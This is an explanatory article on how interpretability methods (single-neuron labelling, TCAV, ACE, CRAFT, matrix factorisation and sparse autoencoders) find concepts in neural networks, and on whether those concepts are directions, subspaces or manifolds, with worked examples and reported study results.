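# Concepts in neural networks as directions, subspaces or manifolds: discovery methods compared

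## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction, a subspace or a manifold?

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a concept is a recurring, meaningful property of inputs that a trained network represents, such as the colour red in a photograph or the day of the week in a sentence. Concept discovery is the search for these properties in a network whose designers did not specify where they would be represented. Every discovery method assumes in advance what shape a concept takes in the space of the network's internal states. Most assume a single direction, others a plane or a larger flat subspace, and a few a curved surface, or manifold.

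Those internal states are called activations. A network processes its input in layers, each with a fixed number of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input or part of an input, such as a patch of an image or a token (a word or piece of a word). *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) studied image networks in which this list has 768 entries. Activation space has one axis per neuron, 768 in this case, and each activation is a point in it. A direction is a vector in this space. The dot product of an activation with a direction of length one measures how far the activation extends along that direction, so a concept represented as a direction can vary only in how strongly it is present.

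A researcher who already has a concept in mind can test for it by labeling some inputs and training a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. But she has to name the right concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe how Nanda and colleagues probed a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black stones versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board by whose stones they were, not by color, which a human observer would try first.

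Concept discovery starts without labels, so nobody has to guess in advance which concepts to look for. The method takes a set of activations and returns candidate concepts, called features. A person then looks at the inputs where a feature is strong and decides what it means, if anything. Without labels, the method needs another rule for what counts as a candidate, and that rule includes an assumption about whether a concept is a direction, a subspace or a manifold.

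### From single neurons to manifolds

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, sorted the shapes then in use into four definitions, each looser than the one before:

- D1: a concept is a single neuron, which is to say one axis of activation space.
- D2: a concept is a direction that need not follow any axis, but the directions of different concepts must stand at right angles to each other. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, returns concepts of this kind.
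- D3: a concept is any direction at all.
- D4: a concept is a linear subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors. In symbols, *C* = span(*c*₁, …, *c*_d), where the number *d* can differ from concept to concept. With *d* = 1 this is a line through the origin, with *d* = 2 a plane through the origin.

Each definition includes the one before it as a special case. The vector for a single neuron has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so the vectors for any two neurons have a dot product of zero and, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* notes, lie at right angles. That makes D1 a case of D2. D3 drops D2's requirement that directions lie at right angles, and a D3 direction spans a line, which is a D4 subspace with *d* = 1.

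Each definition is loosened for a different reason. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is evidence against D1. Vielhaben and colleagues object to D2, arguing that nothing in a network forces concepts to be perpendicular and that related concepts, such as the parts of one animal, probably are not. They also argue that D3 fragments a concept that varies in several ways into many one-dimensional pieces, which makes the explanation longer.

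D4 can be generalized in two steps, first to affine subspaces and then to manifolds. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a constant vector, such as a plane that misses the origin. If the shift is zero, it is a D4 subspace. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up but may curve overall, so a flat sheet is a manifold without curvature. The 2024 paper by Vielhaben and colleagues mentions affine subspaces in passing but treats a concept as a manifold in activation space. In practice, the concept is the cloud of activations that lie on that manifold.

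Whether the last step, from D4 to manifolds, is worth taking depends partly on the layer. In 2023 Vielhaben and colleagues stopped at D4 because they concentrated on the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Only linear operations follow that layer, and they held that linear subspaces are the most general structure such operations can separate. For earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear operations, they thought manifolds an interesting idea. The 2024 paper's case for manifolds starts from the manifold hypothesis, the view that data such as images vary in only a few underlying ways and therefore lie near a low-dimensional surface. A method that wrongly treats that surface as flat, or as a round blob with a centre, will mismeasure how close an activation lies to the concept. However, the manifold definition on its own rules out very little, because almost any cloud of activations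 lies on some curved surface. The clustering algorithm therefore has to supply the restrictions that the definition supplies in D1 to D4.

### The days of the week on a circle

Suppose a language model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports such circles in real models. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular unit vectors, and number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. Day *k* is at the angle *θ_k* = 2π*k*/7, at the point *d_k* = cos(*θ_k*) *u* + sin(*θ_k*) *v*.

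A method limited to single directions might find *u*. Reading each day along *u* gives its cosine:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday get the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. A slightly rotated direction separates these pairs, but the values still fall for about half the week and rise for the other half, so no direction puts the days in order. If the network instead placed the days at equal steps along a line, a single direction would order them, but Sunday would be six steps from Monday instead of one.

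The plane spanned by *u* and *v* contains all seven days in their circular order, so a D4 method can return the whole arrangement as one feature. But the plane also contains many points that don't represent any day. The centre of the circle is the average of the seven days and represents none of them. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the circle, far from both Tuesday and Wednesday. Knowing the plane is therefore not enough to tell which of its points the network uses.

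Two counts of dimension come apart here. The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on it, and for the circle one angle is enough. Its linear span, the smallest subspace that contains it, has dimension two. The gap can be wider: a corkscrew curve has intrinsic dimension one and a span of three. (The 2023 paper by Vielhaben and colleagues uses "intrinsic dimension" for the number of basis vectors of a subspace. For the circle that number is two, the dimension of the span.)

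### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind the preference for directions stands the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work cites. Each feature *i* has a direction *w_i*, and an activation *h* is the sum of the directions of whatever is present, each multiplied by its strength *x_i*:

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

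The formula combines two claims, which Engels and colleagues state separately. One-dimensionality means that every concept lies along a single line. Additivity means that an activation is a sum of concepts, only a few of which are present at once.

Elhage and colleagues supported the idea that concepts are directions with evidence and an argument. Their evidence included the famous arithmetic of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They argued that networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read off a direction in one step, while a non-linear code takes several. The word-vector evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

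When the formula includes the circle of days, the activation for a sentence about a Tuesday in Paris might be *d*₁ + *x*_Paris *w*_Paris plus other terms. The day is still one term of a sum, so the representation is still additive. But the day's term is not one-dimensional, because no single vector's strength gives the day.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal research notes, that the original definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed to keep the word "linear" for the second idea, which requires that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a stronger presence of a concept multiplies its vector by a larger number. Neither condition requires a concept to be one-dimensional. Olah thought mathematical linearity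 was much more fundamental than one-dimensionality, because most existing work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas without mathematical linearity even basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights, would be open again.

If scaling a representation changes only the concept's intensity, that restricts the shape of a manifold. All points on a ray from the zero point must have the same meaning at different strengths, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. The days of the week fit this well. Engels and colleagues found that intensity had a direction more or less to itself, so they thought of the whole structure as a cone. A cone has an intrinsic dimension of two (which day, and how strongly) and spans three dimensions.

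A multi-dimensional feature of this sort amounts to a continuous family of one-dimensional ones, which changes how to read a lot of older evidence. In the example, the dot product with *d*₁ is 1.00 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and below zero for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday without error. A linear probe for a property chosen in advance can therefore classify perfectly even when the feature is a circle. Such a result supports additivity but has almost no bearing on whether features are one-dimensional, although papers have often cited such results as evidence for the hypothesis as a whole.

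Csordás and colleagues found that a small recurrent network stores the positions of tokens in concentric shells, which may be a failure of mathematical linearity. The distance from the centre identifies the position, whereas under Olah's rule it should only indicate strength. Lee and colleagues' survey lists both the shells and the circles as counterexamples to the hypothesis, but the circles are a much milder case.

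Engels and colleagues use "linear" in the narrower sense in their paper's title. They explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in that each lies within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. In the same footnote they describe a consensus around the two-part reading, which seems optimistic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still define a strong version (all concepts are best represented by directions) and a weak version (some are), and cite the circles as evidence that many representations are not well described as linear. The circles refute the strong version but not the weak one. As Lee and colleagues complain, no counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that it was not among the "some".

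They propose fixing the network, the layer, the feature and the data, and then asking whether a linear map predicts that feature within a set error. This is a clear improvement, but the answer then depends heavily on how the feature is specified. The circle passes this test if the feature is "which of the seven days", because one can compute the dot product with each of *d*₀ to *d*₆ and pick the largest. It fails if the feature is the number of the day from 0 to 6. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

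Conversely, a defender of directions can call *u* and *v* two ordinary features and the circle just a plot of them. That description is sometimes right. Latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but Engels and colleagues say they split into two separate features, because knowing one tells you little about the other. The circle's two coordinates are not independent in this way, and neither means much in terms of days. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If the vector for midnight on Tuesday lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over several directions that happen to occur together.

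### Superposition

The formula for *h* doesn't limit the number of directions. In a space of *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction is also affected by the others. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy networks that the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs the interference when concepts are sparse, that is, rarely present. They gave a network five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs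 of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Its usual sign is neurons with several unrelated meanings, but Barez and colleagues note that these can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

Engels and colleagues extend superposition to subspaces. They replace one-dimensional features with many low-dimensional ones, each in its own subspace, with all the subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another. The 2023 method of Vielhaben and colleagues rules this out because it assumes that the bases of all the concepts, plus whatever is left over, form a single basis of activation space. Under this assumption, every activation splits into concepts in exactly one way, but the dimensions of the concepts cannot add up to more than the number of neurons.

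Superposition also makes circles harder to interpret, because inputs with separate directions can form one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and rebuild records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input with its own direction, yet the twelve directions formed a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main axes of variation. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts, and a network with limited capacity uses less of it by giving them similar directions. In networks with more capacity, the month directions were closer to right angles to each other and the pattern disappeared.

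Prieto and colleagues contrast this with networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), where the inputs have no such correlations and the circle appears because the network computes with sines and cosines. Removing everything outside those sine and cosine directions still left the network answering 94% of problems correctly, while removing only those directions reduced its accuracy to 3%. They therefore propose checking whether a given circle follows co-occurrence in the data. For days and months in a full-sized language model, this check may not settle why the circle appears, since the words do occur together and the model may well need to count through them too. They leave such cases to future work.

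## How do single-neuron methods and matrix factorisation find concepts?

The oldest methods use definition D1 and interpret each neuron separately. Later ones look for directions that combine many neurons, as in D2 and D3. Researchers developed the methods in this section between 2017 and 2023 on image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses, its activation map. A filter computes the same thing at every position, so these papers treat it as one neuron. An activation is then the list of all the filters' values at one position, or their averages over the whole image.

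### Labelling single neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled neurons by comparing their activation maps with regions that people had marked in images. They merged several datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For a neuron *k* and a concept *c*, the method has three steps:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
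2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep the region above the threshold, *M_k*.
3. Compare *M_k* with the region *L_c* that carries the label *c*, by dividing their overlap by their combined area, summed over the images: IoU = Σ|*M_k* ∩ *L_c*| / Σ|*M_k* ∪ *L_c*|.

A neuron counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio (intersection over union) exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, which two regions of equal size reach when about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

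People also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that those neurons detect. A neuron that detects something outside Broden's list gets a poor score however clear its meaning is, so the method can only find concepts that somebody has already labelled.

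Bau and colleagues tested whether random combinations of neurons are as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves, as earlier researchers had claimed. They rotated the axes of the 256-neuron layer at random. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Neuron axes therefore match concepts much better than random directions do. But the test covered only random rotations, so a deliberately chosen direction could still match a concept better than any neuron does.

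Network Dissection also leaves open whether the network used a neuron for a particular decision. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, took up that question. Their method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output score and distributes it backwards. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R_j* among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

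*R*_(i←j) = (*z_ij* / *z_j*) *R_j*

If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. CRP adds a mask at a chosen layer that passes on the relevance of one neuron and sets the rest to zero, so the pixel heatmap reflects that neuron alone. To interpret the neuron, a researcher looks at the images where it was most relevant. These can differ from the images where it was most active, because a strongly active neuron may contribute nothing to the outcome.

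Achtibat and colleagues tested the explanations on non-experts, 25 for each method, who judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they recognised a real influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time. The next best method, a heatmap method called Grad-CAM, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants still rated CRP's explanations the least clear.

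The same paper contains good evidence against treating one neuron as one concept. Filter 361 in a VGG-16 network helped it recognise safes, whistles and mops from watermark text on the photographs, but also pumas from their whiskers and spider webs from their threads. Removing the filter to fix the watermark problem might therefore harm the other classes. Buttons involved several filters. Those for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while another filter did the reverse. Achtibat and colleagues expected sets of filters to encode concepts in general, although they examined filters one at a time in most of their experiments.

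### From neurons to directions

One could still describe filter 361 as a detector of thin white lines, but other neurons respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each neuron, so its results don't show which neurons are polysemantic. The method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) can give one neuron several labels, such as polka dots and metal textures. This describes the neuron more accurately, but its activation still doesn't show which of the two is in the image.

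A direction that combines several neurons can sometimes isolate a concept that no single neuron isolates. Suppose neuron A responds to dog noses and metal poles, and neuron B responds equally strongly to poles but not to noses. Subtracting B's activation from A's leaves a response to noses alone. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that combinations of neurons can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons in this way. Superposition limits this method, because some of the overlapping directions will also respond to several concepts.

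Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used the same labelled regions as Network Dissection but learned a weight for every filter. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), Fong and Vedaldi found that 16 non-zero weights were optimal for explaining objects. This suggests that an object concept needs more than one neuron but far fewer than all of them.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by example. A user collects some images of stripes and some random images, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the method (called TCAV) computes how the zebra score *h* would change if an image's activation *a* moved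 slightly along *v*:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which *S* is positive. Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5.

TCAV still requires someone to name the concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removes this requirement. ACE cuts images of one class into segments at three resolutions, computes an activation for each segment and groups similar activations with k-means, a clustering algorithm that represents each group by its average. After removing outliers, it ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. In a test with about 30 participants, people correctly picked the odd image out of six 99% of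 the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. When asked to describe a concept in a word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE also showed that, in basketball images, the players' jerseys mattered more to the classifier than the ball. Of 50 training images the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

A segment in ACE belongs to one cluster or none, so ACE cannot assign it two concepts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced clustering with matrix factorisation, which describes an activation as a mixture of concepts. The framework, ICE, can rebuild the activation from the mixture, feed it to the rest of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation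 (NMF). PCA preserved predictions best, with NMF close behind and k-means last. They preferred NMF because its concepts did better in their human experiments.

### CRAFT, step by step

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also builds on NMF. It starts with images that the network assigns to one class, including misclassified ones, so that the analysis covers the network's mistakes. It then takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to full size. ACE instead isolates irregular segments and fills the space around them with a uniform value, which can distort the activations.

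Each crop gives one activation, averaged over positions, and these activations form the rows of a matrix *A*. CRAFT assumes that they contain no negative numbers, which holds for networks whose layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries that minimise

½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖²

The columns of *W* are the concept vectors, and Fel and colleagues used 25 in every experiment. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in a crop. The factorisation expresses many activations at once as weighted sums of concept vectors, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

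For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and its activations for four crops from chainsaw pictures can be factorised exactly using two concept vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The crops that score highest on these vectors might show saw blades and tree trunks.

| Crop | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Blade | Trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
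| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Crop 3, for instance, is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The factorisation separates the two concepts even though neuron 2 is polysemantic here. That neuron has the same value in crops 1 and 3, although only crop 3 contains a trunk.

Because NMF bans negative numbers, the blade and trunk vectors are the only solution here, apart from their order and scale. Without the ban, (2, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 3) would rebuild the table just as well, with crop 1 as two parts "blade and trunk" minus two parts "trunk". The result also depends on having crops 1 and 2, which each show one concept alone. If only crops 3 and 4 were available, their activations could serve as the two concept vectors, and NMF would not necessarily find the blade and trunk vectors. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF solutions are not unique in general. They found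 little variation between runs, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

Some concepts are too coarse to interpret because the late layers of a classifier pull images of the same class together, which merges concepts. CRAFT splits such a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for it, computing their activations at an earlier layer and factorising again.

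The next step estimates how much each concept matters to the prediction. CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the class score *Y*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers *M* are held fixed:

*S_i* = E[Var(*Y* | *M* of all concepts except *i*)] / Var(*Y*)

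If the score for crop 3 is three times the blade coefficient plus the trunk coefficient, the total Sobol indices are 0.9 for the blade and 0.1 for the trunk. If the score were the product of the two coefficients, each index would be 4/7, because a total index includes a concept's joint effects with others. Fel and colleagues compared the ranking by Sobol index with TCAV's ranking on 100,000 images. Removing concepts in Sobol order lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order, and adding them in Sobol order raised it faster.

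Finally, CRAFT draws a heatmap for each concept. The coefficients come from an optimisation, so there is no formula to differentiate directly. Fel and colleagues instead used the conditions that hold at the optimum to work out how a coefficient responds to a small change in the activation. An ordinary heatmap method can then trace the coefficient back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet50 classifier had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

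### What people could do with CRAFT's concepts

To test whether such explanations help, Fel and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

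| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Red foxes and kit foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT had a large advantage on the classifier of huskies and wolves, which had a known bias. Its 32 participants averaged about 94% correct, against 62% for people without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT's lead of 0.02 over the best heatmap is too small to mean much with a group of 32. For foxes, a test of complex failures, CRAFT's participants did worse than people who had seen no explanation.

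A separate study with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople tested the recursion. Participants looked for an intruder among five crops. Experts found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.18). Laypeople improved from 61.1% to 67.0% (*p* = 0.043). Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, and about three quarters of choices in both groups favoured the sub-concept as the better fit. Sub-concepts therefore seem more coherent. But neither study compared directions with any other shape, so a good result could mean that directions are useful summaries even where the network's representation is more complicated.

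### One problem under different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the clustering in ACE and the factorisations in ICE and CRAFT solve the same problem. Each method looks for a *U* and a *W* that make *UW*ᵀ as close as possible to *A*, and the methods differ only in their constraints on *U* and *W*. This is dictionary learning, in which the concept vectors in *W* are the atoms of the dictionary and *U* holds the coefficients for rebuilding each activation from them.

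The paper compared three sets of constraints on the penultimate layer of several classifiers, averaging over ten classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Zero coefficients | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | each activation uses one atom, with coefficient 1 | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | atoms are perpendicular and of length one | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
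| NMF | no negative numbers in *U* or *W* | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Instability measures how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the data.

The chainsaw crops show the effects of these constraints. With two clusters, k-means leaves crop 1 by itself and represents the other three by their average, (1.33, 2, 4), which loses the blades in crops 3 and 4. PCA can rebuild all four crops exactly, but it cannot return both the blade and the trunk vector, because their dot product is 1 and PCA requires 0. It can also miss a concept that hardly varies. For example, if every picture of a dog shows a head, the head adds nothing to the variance that PCA is designed to capture. Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise, which is reasonable given these numbers, although an average over ten classes is limited evidence.

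Writing the activations as *UW*ᵀ already treats each concept as a direction, before any of these constraints are added. Each concept gets one column of *W*, and each activation gets one number for it. The circle of weekdays would therefore need at least two columns, and nothing in the factorisation would show that they belong together. Fel and colleagues justify the linear form by saying that it makes concepts easier to understand, which is a reason to want directions but not evidence that networks use them. Their paper mentions subspace concepts only in passing, as a departure from the usual one-dimensional approach.

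*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents CRAFT in full, including its assumption that activations are non-negative. That assumption fails for many layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, because those layers produce both positive and negative activations. Much of the work on these models now uses sparse autoencoders, in which a small network computes *U* with a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients per activation. Fel and colleagues had already included sparse autoencoders as a fourth case of the dictionary problem. Single neurons are no longer the default unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, whether it is a direction or a low-dimensional manifold, and expect that strengthening or suppressing it will change the model's behaviour accordingly.

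## How do sparse autoencoders and archetypal analysis represent a concept?

Like CRAFT, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes an activation as a weighted sum of atoms. An SAE finds the weights for a new activation in one pass through a small network, whereas CRAFT must solve an optimisation problem. An SAE also accepts activations of either sign and learns from data in batches. Researchers can therefore train it on billions of activations, with a dictionary many times larger than the layer. Archetypal analysis, an older statistical method, describes each data point as a mixture of a few extreme examples.

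### Encoder, decoder and loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes a strength *z_i* for each feature *i*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the atoms *w_i*:

*z_i* = ReLU(*e_i* · (*h* − *b*) + *β_i*)

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z_n* *w_n*

Training adjusts the encoder vectors *e_i*, the atoms *w_i* and the constants *b* and *β_i* to minimise

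‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z_n*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and *λ* controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, an SAE can lower this penalty without making the strengths any sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom, for example, halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of the atoms at one.

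The L1 penalty also weakens features that should be active. If *b* is zero and an activation is exactly 3 times one atom, the loss is (3 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest at *z* = 3 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, the strength is 2.5 instead of 3, so the reconstruction is too short.

Two later designs avoid this bias. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold *θ_i*. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, and its penalty counts the active features (the L0 penalty) instead of adding up their strengths. For an SAE with four features, the three designs turn the encoder's raw values into these strengths:

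| Raw values | ReLU | TopK, *k* = 1 | JumpReLU, *θ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.4, 0.2, −1 | 3, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 0.2, −1 | 3, 2, 0.2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |

ReLU keeps the weak values. Lowering *β_i* would remove them but also lower the strong values. TopK removes them, but it also discards a 2 in the second row because it allows the same number of features for every activation.

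JumpReLU's thresholds are harder to train. For a single activation, a tiny change in *θ_i* almost never switches a feature on or off, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. The average loss over many activations does have one, because some raw values always lie near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived it as

(E[*I_i* | raw value = *θ_i*] − *λ*) · *p_i*(*θ_i*)

Here *p_i*(*θ_i*) is the density of raw values at the threshold, and *I_i* measures how much the reconstruction error increases when the feature switches off there. If *I_i* exceeds *λ*, training lowers the threshold, and otherwise it raises it. The method estimates the slope from the raw values in a narrow window around the threshold.

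On Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 features reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs of equal sparsity. Human and automated raters found both methods' features about equally interpretable. TopK remains common, and *Llama Scope* (2024) used it to extract millions of features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rays and cones

ReLU and JumpReLU never produce negative strengths. TopK could, but Gao and colleagues add a ReLU to it and report that this makes no visible difference to training, because the *k* largest values are almost always positive. A feature's contribution *z_i* *w_i* therefore lies on a ray that starts at zero and runs along *w_i*. A PCA component can also have a negative coefficient, so its contribution can lie anywhere on the full line through zero.

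The sums of points on several rays form a cone. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild any point in the upper right quarter of the plane, such as (3, 0.5), but no point outside it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe SAE reconstructions as lying in such a cone, and the linear representation hypothesis as modelling each concept as a ray. The constant *b* moves the tip of the cone away from zero. Because the circle of weekdays goes all the way round its plane, an SAE needs at least three atoms to rebuild it exactly, while PCA needs two components.

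### What SAEs have achieved

SAEs provide some of the best evidence for treating concepts as directions. They are trained without labels, yet many of their features match recognisable things. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from earlier work, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models. In protein models, some features correlate with binding sites.

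The method also works at a large scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. In earlier tests, up to 90% of features had stopped activating, but two changes to the training reduced this to 7%. Gao and colleagues also collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to check whether SAEs find concepts that people would expect, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. On the small model GPT-2, SAE features did substantially better than single entries of the activation.

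Bhalla and colleagues, who criticize SAEs in other respects, cite more recent work that used them to debug deployed models and to identify candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. These uses suggest that SAE directions have some systematic relation to what the networks represent.

Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of an SAE's quality than useful features are. An SAE with unlimited features and *k* = 1 could have an atom for every possible activation, and Gao and colleagues note that it would reconstruct every activation perfectly without finding any structure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their own SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage it does to the model's predictions with the damage from setting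 all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well.

Gao and colleagues also found that their error curves fitted better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. Concepts that are not directions are one possible source of the remaining error, but the curves don't show whether it comes from them or from noise.

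A feature's label can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature activates on every "stop".

### Archetypal analysis

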